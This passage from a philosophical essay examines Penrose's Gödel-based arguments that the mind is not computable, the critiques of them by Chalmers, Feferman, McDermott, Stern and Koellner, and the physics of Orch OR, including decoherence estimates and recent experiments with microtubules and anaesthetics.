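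Penrose's books *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) revived the case Lucas made in 1961. *Shadows* contains two arguments. The first is a more cautious version of Lucas's, and Penrose still considers it the real reason to reject mechanism. The second was new and does not require anyone to inspect a formal system and see that it is sound. The journal *Psyche* published nine commentaries on the book, and Penrose replied in January 1996. Among the commentators, only Chalmers had discussed the second argument in detail.

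### The first argument

Suppose that a mathematician's methods for showing that programs run for ever amount to an algorithm A. Given a program and an input, A halts only if it has established that the program never halts on that input. A is sound if it is never wrong about this. With all programs numbered, the argument goes as follows:

1. Use A to examine whether program *n* halts on input *n*. This task depends only on the number *n*, so some program in the numbering carries it out. Call it program *k*.
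2. Run program *k* on input *k*. This is the very computation in which A examines whether program *k* halts on input *k*.
3. If the computation halted, A would have established that it never halts. Since A is sound, that is impossible.
4. So the computation never halts, and A never establishes this.
5. Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and conclude that program *k* never halts on input *k*. That person knows something that A cannot establish, so A does not capture all of that person's methods.

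Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. He later remarked that none of the nine commentators had disputed this conclusion. Even the most hostile of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, calls it correct but "harmless to AI research". Chalmers also accepts it, and Gödel reached much the same conclusion in his 1951 lecture.

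Mechanists can therefore accept the first argument up to this point. People might be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one they cannot recognise as sound. To refute mechanism, Penrose has to rule out both possibilities.

The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, found a number of technical errors in Penrose's mathematics, including a confusion between consistency and a stronger property called omega-consistency. He also noticed that Penrose sometimes used "sound" to mean that everything a system proves about arithmetic is true, and at other times to mean only that the system is right whenever it proves that some program never halts.

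For systems that contain Peano arithmetic (PA), this weaker kind of soundness is equivalent to consistency. If such a system wrongly proved that a program never halts, it could also prove that the program does halt by working through its run step by step, and so it would be inconsistent.

Feferman did not think that the errors by themselves undermined Penrose's case, and Penrose accepted the corrections. Feferman also considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, and he agreed that mathematicians find proofs through insight rather than by mechanically searching through all possible ones. But he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen his conviction.

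### Whether people could recognise their own algorithm as sound

Chalmers considers two ways in which people might learn that the system F behind their reasoning is sound. One is to discover that F captures their reasoning and then infer that F is sound because they are. Neuroscientists could perhaps discover this by studying brains, but they would be relying on observations, which are not part of F. Adding such outside information to F could make it possible to prove, without contradiction, that F is consistent and that G(F) is true. A contradiction arises only if people can identify F by reasoning alone, and Chalmers sees no reason to think that they could find out by introspection which formal system they are.

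Alternatively, Penrose argues in *Shadows*, people might examine F without knowing that it is theirs and see that it is sound. If F can establish that its axioms are true, so can we. We could also see that its rules of inference are valid, since it is hard to believe that mathematicians rely on rules they would find "fundamentally dubious" on inspection. A system with true axioms and valid rules is sound.

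Chalmers replies that F need not look like a textbook system of logic. It might be a simulation of an entire human brain that takes in a mathematical statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Like any program, the simulation corresponds to some set of axioms and rules, but these rules may be about as complicated as the simulation itself. A person who looked at such a rule could not tell whether it was valid. Chalmers adds that many existing AI programs, such as neural networks, do not divide into axioms and rules of inference either.

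This reply seems to me­chanists to settle the matter, and it does remove the support that Penrose's argument needs.

Penrose could still ask whether mathematicians use any rule whose validity they cannot see. Chalmers thinks they might when they repeatedly add Gödel sentences to a system, as in the later rounds of Lucas's game. People can check the methods of everyday mathematics, but they may extend such a series of additions soundly without being able to analyse how. Turing proved in 1939 that for every program that never halts, some series of this kind, starting from Peano arithmetic, leads to a proof that the program never halts. Feferman, like Hofstadter, says that no algorithm covers all these extensions.

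Penrose also says that people recognise a system as sound by understanding what it is about, seeing that its axioms are true of numbers or sets and that its rules preserve truth. Feferman objects that there are other ways to become confident in G(F). Proof theorists have shown that various systems are consistent if some other system is, which helps when there are better reasons to trust the other system. Feferman also doubts that set theory has a definite subject matter for its axioms to be true of. Gödel said in a 1933 lecture that the Platonism behind the axioms of set theory "cannot satisfy any critical mind".

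In his reply to Chalmers, Penrose conceded that a sound algorithm whose soundness no human could perceive is logically possible, but he had meant to show that it is far-fetched. Such an algorithm would have to deal correctly with mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, a skill that was no use to our remote ancestors. He finds it more plausible that natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics.

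A mechanist can accept that natural selection may well have favoured a general ability that turned out to work for mathematics, but this gives no reason to think that the ability is non-computable. Penrose argues that if such a simple, general ability were an algorithm, we could know that algorithm, and his first argument would then apply to it. However, an ability can seem simple to the person who has it and still depend on brain processes that nobody could survey.

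### Mistakes and the ideal mathematician

McDermott thinks mathematicians are not sound. In 1879 A. B. Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody published the flaw in it for eleven years. McDermott says the mathematical community was in a state of contradiction during that time, and he sees no reason to think any other period has been different.

Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that he is concerned with what they can perceive in principle. In *Shadows* he marks a robot mathematician's "unassailable" conclusions with a star, to distinguish them from its mistakes. McDermott asks what the star corresponds to in human practice. Publication in a good journal is not enough, since some published errors have gone unnoticed for over a century. He complains that Penrose wants unassailability "to be both informal and guaranteed accurate".

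Penrose replied that this was his point. If mathematicians can guarantee that a set of rules is sound, they can also guarantee its Gödel sentence, so no set of rules captures everything they can guarantee. He added that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse too. But a method can be reliable enough for science without being infallible, and McDermott expects only that algorithms will someday be "just as good, and just as fallible, as human mathematicians".

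Chalmers prefers not to base his objection to Penrose's argument on human error. If the argument failed only because people make errors, he says, then no sound system could duplicate certain parts of our arithmetical ability. Our unsoundness would be essential to our seeing that Gödel sentences are true. He finds this implausible, so he grants that people have a sound underlying competence, even if they sometimes make mistakes in using it.

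Penrose also tried to show that a computation could remove the errors. He knew that the program controlling an intelligent robot might be too complicated to understand, but the procedures for building and training the robot would be known. He therefore considered every robot those procedures could produce in every possible simulated environment. The number of combinations would be finite, so a single enormous computation could in principle run them all and remove occasional mistakes by majority vote.

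McDermott reconstructs the core of this argument in a more general form:

1. Let Q be any method for determining whether programs halt. Assume that its answers to questions up to a given length are always right once it has stood by them for a fixed time. For example, mathematicians might have 500 years to solve a problem and another 500 to look for errors.
2. Write a program that collects Q's settled answers to all questions up to that length and draws their logical consequences. Given the text of another program, it halts if it finds that this other program never halts on its own text.
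3. The limit on length appears in the new program only as a number, so raising the limit hardly lengthens the program. With a high enough limit, a question about the new program itself is short enough for Q to consider.
4. Ask whether the new program halts on its own text. By the reasoning of the first argument, it does not, and Q never settles the question.

McDermott calls this "quite ingenious" and accepts that any such reliable method is incomplete. But people can know the answer Q misses only if they know Q is reliable. Since mathematicians depend on colleagues, teachers and much else, Q might have to simulate a whole community and its surroundings, if not the universe. McDermott doubts that anyone could prove such a simulation reliable, so the argument does not show that people can know the answer Q misses.

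Penrose admits that it may not seem unreasonable to suppose that real mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they strive for is not. He asks how a computational being could have access to such an ideal. One possible answer is that it approximates the ideal, as a program that proves some true statements approximates the set of all true statements, which no program can list.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, another commentator, raised the same objection as David Boyer, that some program could reproduce a person's finite output. Penrose replied that astronomers have only finitely many observations of the solar system, yet can still infer physical laws from them. He added that a table of prepared answers to every possible conversation would be absurdly large, and that whoever filled in the mathematical answers would need understanding to get them right. That is a fair answer to anyone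 who proposes a table, but mechanists usually have in mind a program that works out the answers.

### The second argument

Penrose presents his second argument partly as a story, in which a robot mathematician debates with its human creator and goes mad when it sees where the reasoning leads. McDermott thinks the robot could simply have admitted that it occasionally makes mistakes. Without the story, the argument concerns an idealised human mathematician who considers a formal system F. "I am F" is shorthand for the claim that F captures every method of mathematical proof that humans can in principle use. The mathematician reasons as follows:

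1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be the system F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On the present supposition this axiom is true, and adding a truth to a sound system gives another sound system. So F′ is sound.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the Gödel sentence G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. I have now established that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. I did this by reasoning alone, without knowing whether I am F.
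6. If I am F, then F can prove whatever I can establish, including the conditional in step 5. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ can prove G(F′).
7. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Lucas needed to know that the machine was consistent. In Penrose's second argument, the soundness of F follows from the supposition that F is the mathematician's own system, so F's complexity does not matter. Chalmers thinks this argument avoids the obvious flaws in Lucas's argument and Penrose's first, and says that "no knockdown refutation immediately presents itself".

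Chalmers's version starts from "I know that I am F" and shows only that nobody could know this. He says even that would be awkward for AI, since it would mean we could not discover by experiment which system we are. Penrose insists that he needs only "if I were F". From this he concludes that no formal system anyone could specify captures human proof, whether or not anyone comes to believe that it does. The difference matters because Benacerraf and other critics of Lucas are willing to say that people are machines but do not know which machines they are.

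McDermott rejects the inference from "I am F" to "F is sound", which Penrose also relies on elsewhere in the book. A program is a formal system in the sense that exact rules take it from one state to the next, but this does not make its outputs the theorems of a consistent theory. McDermott imagines a program that responds to almost any sentence P by printing "P and not-P", but correctly answers "False" to "The earth is flat". This program constantly contradicts itself even though it follows its rules perfectly. If someone showed McDermott a program and claimed that it embodied him, he would have no reason to think its conclusions were always correct.

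Penrose would reply that F captures methods of proof, not everything a mathematician happens to say, and that the point of a proof is to produce belief. McDermott's example therefore does not refute step 2 for an ideal mathematician, but it does show that the argument has little bearing on programs that merely behave like actual mathematicians.

### Believing in one's own consistency

Chalmers identifies the problem as the mathematician's certainty that their own reasoning is sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, another commentator, he shows that this certainty leads to a contradiction even without assuming that the mathematician is a formal system. The derivation adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb.

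Consider any reasoner, computational or not, that can do Peano arithmetic and think about its own beliefs. Write B(A) for "the reasoner believes A", and B(false) for "the reasoner believes a contradiction". "Assert" here means to assert unassailably. Chalmers makes four assumptions:

1. If the reasoner can assert A, it can also assert B(A).
2. The reasoner can assert that if it believes A, and believes that A implies C, then it believes C.
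3. The reasoner can assert that if it believes A, then it believes that it believes A.
4. The reasoner can assert that it does not believe a contradiction.

Gödel's method of construction yields a sentence S that is equivalent to "the reasoner does not believe S". The construction does not depend on the reasoner being a machine. In slightly shortened form, the derivation is:

| Line | What the reasoner can assert | Why |
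|---|---|---|
| a | S if and only if not B(S) | Construction of S |
| b | If B(S), then B(not B(S)) | Line a, with assumptions 1 and 2 |
| c | If B(S), then B(B(S)) | Assumption 3 |
| d | If B(S), then B(false) | Lines b and c, since the two beliefs contradict each other |
| e | Not B(S) | Line d and assumption 4 |
| f | S | Lines a and e |
| g | B(S) | Line f and assumption 1 |
| h | B(false) | Lines d and g |

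Line h contradicts assumption 4. The derivation extends the point of Gödel's second theorem to any reasoner that meets the first three assumptions, whether it is a machine or a non-computable mind.

Penrose blames his contradiction on the supposition that a formal system captures human reasoning. Chalmers replies that a similar contradiction arises without that supposition, so Penrose has "pointed to a false culprit". One could instead reject one of the first three assumptions, but they seem harmless, and Chalmers thinks Penrose tacitly relies on them anyway. Chalmers concludes that human reasoning may be sound, but people cannot know unassailably that it is.

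### Penrose's restriction to programs that never halt

Penrose thought it far too drastic to conclude that mathematicians cannot consistently trust their own methods of proof. In his view, a reasoner can believe in its own soundness as long as there are limits on what it may assert. He restricted the argument to statements that a particular computation never halts.

He illustrates this with an imaginary reasoner that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. No program could do this, because doing so would solve the halting problem. The reasoner may privately believe that all its assertions are true, but it officially asserts only whether computations halt. For this reasoner, the sentence S in the derivation is not about whether some computation halts, so the reasoner never has to assert it and the contradiction does not arise. Penrose compares this restriction to the mathematical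 rule that one may reason about sets, and sets of sets, but not about the set of all sets.

The restriction blocks Chalmers's derivation, but it also causes problems for Penrose's argument. If F contains only statements that particular computations never halt, it does not contain the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′) is true", because "I am F" is about everything humans can prove. The mathematician may reflect on this conditional in private, but step 6 requires F to prove it.

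Suppose instead that F may contain other statements, and that "sound" means only that F is right whenever it proves that a computation never halts. Step 3 is then unjustified, because adding a truth to a system that is sound in this weaker sense can make it inconsistent. One example, which Feferman's review uses to correct a different claim in the book, is PA with the added false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This system is consistent, since PA cannot prove its own consistency, so its Gödel sentence is true. But the Gödel sentence implies that PA is consistent, so adding it produces a contradiction.

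The logician Johannes Stern makes the same objection in general terms in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*. He finds that if one restricts Penrose's principles about human provability to statements of arithmetic, one can no longer infer that F′ is sound from the soundness of F, or that the conditional is humanly provable from the fact that someone has established it.

### Truth, provability and paradox

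Penrose said in his reply that he would welcome a professional logician's view of these questions. Several logicians have since tried to write the second argument out in full. Stern's first reconstruction uses two principles about what is humanly provable:

- If a statement is humanly provable, it is true.
- If someone has proved a statement, it is humanly provable. This includes statements that are themselves about human provability.

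The first principle justifies the claim that F is sound, and the second lets the mathematician attribute the conditional in step 5 to F. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that these two principles, though they seem almost trivial, are inconsistent when combined with elementary arithmetic.

To see why, let U be a statement equivalent to "U is not humanly provable". If U were humanly provable, then by the first principle it would be true, and so it would not be humanly provable. Hence U is not humanly provable. But this is equivalent to U, so we have proved U, and by the second principle U is humanly provable. This contradiction resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), and deriving it does not involve F or any machine.

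Stern credits Chalmers and the logician Stewart Shapiro with noticing earlier that Penrose's principles are inconsistent. Shapiro also considered the standard remedies. One replaces human provability with a hierarchy of notions, each applying only to statements about the levels below it. The same problem then recurs at each level, and nobody can draw the general conclusion Penrose wants. Another remedy separates the paradoxical statements from the harmless ones, but no one has found a satisfactory way to do this. Penrose would also need a way that an algorithm could apply, because he assumes for the sake of argument that a formal system captures human reasoning.

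These are the kind of paradoxes that Gödel had hoped logicians would resolve. One approach is to treat truth as the source of the trouble, adopt a consistent theory of truth, and state the principles about provability in terms of it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, follows this approach. He finds that Penrose's argument needs notions of truth and provability that can apply to statements containing those same notions. He therefore uses a system called DTK, which adds human provability to a theory of truth devised by Feferman. In DTK:

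- Gödel's disjunction is provable. Either the mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.
- Penrose's argument is invalid.
- Neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted, so Penrose's conclusion is left open.

The third result still holds when Koellner strengthens the principles about provability, and he gives reasons to believe that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help. The result shows that one can accept a natural theory of truth and provability, along with Gödel's theorems, and consistently hold either view about the mind. It does not show that Penrose's conclusion is false. The disjunction itself is also disputed, and Avron points to three critical papers in a 2016 collection, one of them by Koellner.

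Stern asks whether any consistent theory could support Penrose's steps. He finds that Koellner's reconstruction tacitly needs two more assumptions about truth. The first is that whatever follows from truths by elementary inference is true, and the second is that a statement of arithmetic is true exactly when what it states is the case. With these additions every step is valid, but the assumptions contradict each other. They still do when Stern restricts the main principles to statements that don't contain the word "true". He calls the argument "simply incoherent" because it depends on a naive notion of truth or provability.

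There are nevertheless theories in which one can derive a conclusion like Penrose's by other means. Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, gives a proof using a theory of truth known as KF, which Maudlin has defended. Let L be the liar sentence, which is equivalent to "L is not true". The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the humanly provable statements are exactly the theorems of some formal system that uses classical logic.
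2. Every such system proves "L or not L", so this statement is humanly provable and therefore true.
3. In KF, if an "or" statement is true, at least one of its parts is true. So either L is true or "not L" is true.
4. If L is true, then "L is not true" is false, and since that is equivalent to L, we get not L. If "not L" is true, we get not L directly, because KF lets us infer any statement from the claim that it is true.
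5. So not L holds in both cases. But not L is equivalent to "L is true", which gives us L as well. This is a contradiction, so there is no such formal system.

The proof is valid in KF, but it does not identify anything that mathematicians can do and machines cannot. It works because KF proves some statements, such as "L or not L", that it also proves are not true. KF also proves that the mind is not a machine, but it cannot prove that this conclusion is true. Stern argues in his paper on Penrose that a proof that relies on this oddity is not convincing, although someone who accepts KF and classical logic would have to accept the result.

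### Where the fallacy lies

Most logicians consider the second argument inconclusive, but they disagree about where it goes wrong. Chalmers blames the assumption that we know we are sound. Stern thinks the problem is more basic and lies in the notions of truth and provability that the argument uses. The two diagnoses are related because the mathematician's claim to soundness relies on the principle that everything humanly provable is true. But if Chalmers is right, mathematicians must give up certainty about their own methods, whereas if Stern is right, it is not yet clear what claim they would be certain of.

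Koellner's diagnosis is also disputed. In the theory of truth behind DTK, some statements are indeterminate, and the usual rules do not apply to them. Koellner says that Penrose breaks this restriction twice, once when he moves from a statement to the claim that it is true and once when he moves from a statement to the claim that it is provable. Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, argue that one can interpret these statements as statements of arithmetic, which makes both steps legitimate. They still find Penrose's argument partly inconclusive.

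Penrose complained that his critics assume his argument has a flaw and then look for it, and that few of them consider whether it might be right. Disagreement about where the flaw lies is weak evidence that there is one. Stronger evidence is that several of Penrose's other assumptions contradict each other even without the supposition that I am F. A contradiction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. Until someone states the other assumptions in a consistent form that still yields his conclusion, the contradiction is no reason to reject that supposition in particular.

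Shapiro declined to say that anyone had refuted such arguments "once and for all". His own objection is that Gödel's theorem becomes relevant only after we idealise human mathematicians so heavily that the question is no longer about anything people would recognise as mechanism. Stern leaves open whether the argument would fare better in a non-classical logic. He suggests, based on his results and those of Shapiro, Koellner, Per Lindström and others, that opponents of mechanism may need an entirely different type of argument, one that does not start from Gödel's theorems.

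## Whether physics allows a non-computable brain

If a mind can do something that no Turing machine can, this ability must have a source. Gödel was willing to look for it outside the brain, but Penrose wants a scientific account and looks for it inside the brain, so he has to make a claim about physics as well as mathematics. If a program can calculate from the laws of physics how the atoms in a brain will move, to any desired accuracy, it can also calculate what the person will say and which proofs they will write down. So if the mind is physical and some of its behaviour is non-computable, some physical process in the brain must be non-computable too.

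The program in this argument only has to behave as someone with such a brain could behave. It does not have to predict what a particular living person will do, which chaos might make impossible.

### Quantum computation is still computation

Many people who look for something special in the brain's physics turn to quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as two different positions. Several particles can also be entangled, which means their joint state cannot be described one particle at a time. A quantum computer uses both effects. Its basic units, qubits, can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, and describing *n* qubits takes up to 2ⁿ numbers, one for each string of *n* zeros and ones.

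An ordinary computer can store the numbers that describe a quantum computer's state to any required accuracy and update them at every step, as long as the quantum computer's settings are computable. For 300 qubits it would need about 10⁹⁰ numbers, so the task is intractable but still computable. A quantum computer can therefore be much faster at some tasks, such as factoring large numbers, but it computes no function that a Turing machine cannot. Measuring the qubits gives a random result, but like a coin toss, this does not add to the functions the machine can compute.

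Evidence that brains use quantum effects would thus not show that they do anything non-computable. In 2015, the physicist Matthew Fisher suggested that the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, inside clusters of calcium phosphate, stay entangled long enough to coordinate distant neurons. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reviews attempts to test this. In one experiment, researchers deepened anaesthesia in mice by lowering their calcium, then injected one of two forms of calcium, only one of which has nuclei with spin. Fisher's proposal implies that the two forms should act differently, but both reversed the deepening about equally well.

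Even if Fisher were right, the brain would be an ordinary quantum computer. Quantum mechanics as physicists know it provides no computational powers beyond those of Turing machines, although Ma and Wang remark that quantum mechanisms in the brain may imply such powers.

### Objective reduction in microtubules

Penrose looks instead to measurement, which quantum mechanics does not fully explain. The theory's central equation, the Schrödinger equation, lets superpositions continue indefinitely, but a measurement always finds a single result. The standard theory adds a rule that measurement collapses a superposition to one random result, but it does not specify what counts as a measurement.

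In Penrose's proposal, objective reduction, collapse happens by itself. Mass curves spacetime, so an object in a superposition of two positions would involve a superposition of two differently curved spacetimes. Penrose argues that this combination is unstable and lasts for roughly the following time:

collapse time ≈ ħ/E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A larger mass in superposition has a larger E_G and collapses sooner. An electron could stay in superposition for longer than the age of the universe. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, E_G must be about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ ÷ 0.025, or 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules. That is about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature.

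Penrose had no detailed proposal for where in the brain this might happen until the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff read *The Emperor's New Mind* and suggested microtubules. These are hollow tubes, about 25 nanometres across, that help cells keep their shape and transport material. They consist of a protein called tubulin. The theory that the two men developed, orchestrated objective reduction or Orch OR, works as follows:

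1. Tubulins act as qubits, each in a superposition of two states.
2. Many tubulins become entangled and carry out a quantum computation while something shields them from their surroundings.
3. When the superposition has lasted for about ħ/E_G, it collapses, leaving each tubulin in a definite state.
4. The collapse is a moment of conscious experience, and the resulting states influence when neurons fire.

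"Orchestrated" refers to proteins attached to the microtubules, which supposedly tune the process.

Hameroff and Penrose first chose a collapse time of 25 milliseconds to match an electrical rhythm in the brain of about 40 cycles per second. Ma and Wang report that this requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in superposition, out of some 10¹⁹ in the brain. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose proposed much faster collapses, about ten million a second, after another group reported vibrations at such frequencies in microtubules. The superposition then has to last only 10⁻⁷ seconds, which is easier to achieve, but it has to include about 10¹⁵ tubulins, which is much harder.

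Perceptions take a few tenths of a second, far longer than these collapses. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubules vibrating at slightly different frequencies produce slower beats, as two nearly identical musical notes do.

### Where the non-computability comes in

A program can calculate ħ/E_G, so the timing of the collapse is computable. In Penrose's proposal, only the result of the collapse is non-computable. In standard quantum mechanics this result is random, but Penrose conjectures that in objective reduction it is neither random nor the output of any algorithm. He suggests that it depends on non-computable information in the fine structure of spacetime, which he associates with mathematical truth.

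He has no equation that determines the result. He expects it to be non-computable mainly because of his argument from Gödel's theorem. If understanding is non-computable and the known laws of physics are computable, the non-computable ingredient must lie where those laws are incomplete. Without the argument from Gödel, there is little reason to prefer this conjecture to the standard view that the result is random.

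Penrose has shown that a deterministic law need not be computable. He describes an imaginary universe whose next state depends on whether a given set of shapes can cover an infinite plane without gaps or overlaps. No algorithm can answer that question for every set of shapes. However, this example gives no reason to think that the collapse of the quantum wave function follows a non-computable law.

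Penrose also cites the physicists Robert Geroch and James Hartle, who pointed out in 1986 that one approach to quantum gravity might make non-computable predictions. The approach adds up contributions from every possible four-dimensional shape of spacetime, and no algorithm can always tell whether two descriptions give the same shape. This is perhaps the best theoretical hint he has, but physicists do not know whether the approach is correct, and it contains no rule for collapse.

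No experiment supports the conjecture that quantum collapse is non-computable, and one would be difficult to design because some program could produce any finite record of collapses. Even if the results departed from the probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts, a new computable law could explain them. A physical theory that implied non-computable results could still gain support through its other predictions, if someone developed one.

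Penrose wants to explain mathematical understanding, and a non-computable collapse would not be enough to do that. The outcomes of collapse in a mathematician's neurons would also have to make the mathematician tend to judge a statement true when it is true. Orch OR does not explain how they would do this.

### Whether a superposition could last in the brain

The other parts of Orch OR are easier to test. For example, the theory requires microtubules to stay in superposition for long enough. A superposition lasts only until its surroundings carry off information about which state the system is in. In a warm, wet cell, other molecules constantly collide with the microtubules and carry off this information. Physicists call the resulting loss of quantum behaviour decoherence.

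Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly quantum superpositions in the brain break down. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, which is roughly 10 nanometres thick. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of those ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell. One collision with a water molecule is enough to fix an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, which destroys the superposition.

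Tegmark calculated decoherence times between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, with the longest for microtubules, while the relevant brain processes take between 0.001 and 0.1 seconds. He concluded that the brain activity that matters for thinking is classical and that ordinary neural network models are adequate in this respect.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied that Tegmark had calculated the wrong thing. According to *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 comparison of the estimates, they accepted his result for firing neurons but not for microtubules. Tegmark had assumed superpositions of states tens of nanometres apart, while Orch OR uses separations of about 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of an atomic nucleus. Another objection, in *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems* (2010), is that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions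 last longer at higher temperatures, contrary to experience.

With their corrections, Hagan and colleagues calculated times of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Ma and Wang give Hagan's result as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, which contradicts Hagan's paper. The corrected times are long enough for the 2014 version of Orch OR, but at least 250 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds the original version required. Hagan and colleagues reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds by supposing that a gel of protein filaments around the microtubules orders the nearby water, which protects the microtubules.

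The reply gives good reasons to doubt Tegmark's figure for microtubules. But a founder of Orch OR co-wrote it, and its longest coherence times depend on unconfirmed assumptions about conditions inside neurons. Even a superposition that lasted a whole second would at most make the brain a quantum computer.

### Looking for radiation from collapse

The physicist Lajos Diósi proposed a model of collapse with essentially the same formula for the collapse time as Penrose's. In Diósi's model, collapse also jolts charged particles at random, which makes them give off faint radiation. In a study published in 2020, Diósi, Sandro Donadi, Catalina Curceanu and others looked for this radiation from a germanium crystal in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where about 1,400 metres of rock block most cosmic rays.

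The model predicts stronger radiation when the mass of each atomic nucleus is less spread out. Penrose's ideas suggest a spread of about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres for the cooled crystal. The team detected so little radiation that the spread would have to be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about ten times larger. This rules out the simplest version of the model, in which gravity alone fixes every quantity.

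In 2022 some of the same physicists argued that a version of Orch OR based on Diósi's model is very implausible. Penrose's own proposal does not predict the radiation, so the experiment does not exclude it. Detecting the radiation would have been important evidence that gravity causes collapse, but it would not have supported non-computability, because the results of collapse are random in Diósi's model.

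### Experiments with microtubules and anaesthetics

In 2023 a group that included Hameroff measured how far energy from ultraviolet light travels between molecules of tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin. In purified microtubules it travelled about 6.6 nanometres, which Ma and Wang say is hard to explain by classical hopping from one molecule to the next. The 2026 paper *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* notes that the distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. In 2024 another group reported that large networks of tryptophan emit light cooperatively, a quantum effect called superradiance.

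These experiments suggest that microtubules have interesting quantum properties outside the body, and that anaesthetics affect some of them. They do not come close to demonstrating what Orch OR requires. The energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin unit, about 8 nanometres, while the theory needs billions of tubulins in a single superposition. An excitation passing between tryptophans also differs from a superposition of masses whose gravity could cause a collapse.

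*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) bears more directly on consciousness. The researchers gave eight male rats epothilone B, a drug that binds to microtubules and stabilises them. If isoflurane causes unconsciousness partly by acting on microtubules, the drug might delay its effect. The researchers placed each rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose the reflex of turning over when on its back. Those doing the timing did not know which injections contained the drug. After receiving the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex, and seven of the eight became slower.

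Every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so the rats might simply have developed a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues cautiously estimated that tolerance could explain about 40 seconds of the 69-second delay, and some of their other estimates suggested no tolerance. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the delay was 13 to 43 seconds, which includes the 40 seconds that tolerance might explain. In a separate group of four rats that never received the drug, the time to unconsciousness also rose by 69 seconds between the early and late sessions of a series lasting about 70 days. A control group on the same schedule as the eight rats, but given only drug-free injections, would have been a much better test.

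Another team has since reported that drugs acting on microtubules change sensitivity to isoflurane in mice. *Conscious active inference II*, a 2025 paper from the laboratory that ran the rat study, calls this a dramatic confirmation. Ma and Wang agree that the mouse study broadly replicates the effect, but they want larger studies by independent laboratories that publish their plans in advance.

Even if the effect is real, it may have nothing to do with quantum mechanics. Khan and colleagues allow that anaesthetics bound to microtubules could disrupt transport inside neurons and so weaken the signals between them. They prefer the quantum explanation because Orch OR specifically predicts that microtubules are a target, and because other proteins seem to account for isoflurane's effect on signalling. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, also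 from 2025, adds that decades of research on receptors have produced no unified explanation of anaesthesia. But anaesthetics may have several targets, and Khan and colleagues cite evidence that some of these receptors contribute to unconsciousness.

In 2022 two researchers also claimed to have detected entanglement in living human brains. They reported unusual magnetic resonance signals that followed the heartbeat and weakened when people fell asleep. A critic answered that blood flow and other classical effects could produce such signals. Ma and Wang found no independent replication. They conclude that no quantum theory of consciousness yet meets all three of their requirements: the process is physically feasible, the theory explains why the process produces experience, and experiments can distinguish the theory from classical alternatives. None of the experiments they review tests whether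 any process in the brain is non-computable.

### Waves and infinitely precise numbers

People have also looked for non-computable physics outside collapse. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that, under the wave equation in three dimensions, a wave can start in a computable state and evolve into one whose height no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy at every point.

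A simplified example shows how this is possible. All programs are numbered, and a wave starts out flat except for a ripple at the *n*th place for each program *n* that halts. The ripple's steepness depends only on *n*, but the whole ripple is smaller the longer the program takes to halt. A computer can calculate the wave's starting height at any point to any accuracy, because it only has to run the programs until further ripples would be too small to matter. It cannot calculate the starting steepness everywhere, because the steepness at the *n*th place shows whether program *n* halts. When a wave converges on a point, the height it produces there depends on how steep it was at the start, so that height becomes non-computable too.

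No physical wave could carry this information. If a ripple's height starts at one metre and halves with every step the program takes, a program that halts after 200 steps has a ripple about 10⁻⁶⁰ metres high, which the slightest disturbance would hide. Penrose discussed the result in *The Emperor's New Mind* and conceded that physicists would not normally accept such a jagged starting wave. The non-computability disappears for smoother waves.

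The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann proposed another route in the 1990s, partly in work with the mathematician Eduardo Sontag. They studied artificial neural networks, in which units pass signals through connections of different strengths, called weights. Networks whose weights are all fractions can compute exactly what Turing machines can, but networks whose weights can be any real numbers can also compute non-computable functions. For example, one weight could be a decimal whose *n*th digit is 1 if program *n* halts and 0 if it does not. The network could then solve the halting problem by reading off the digits.

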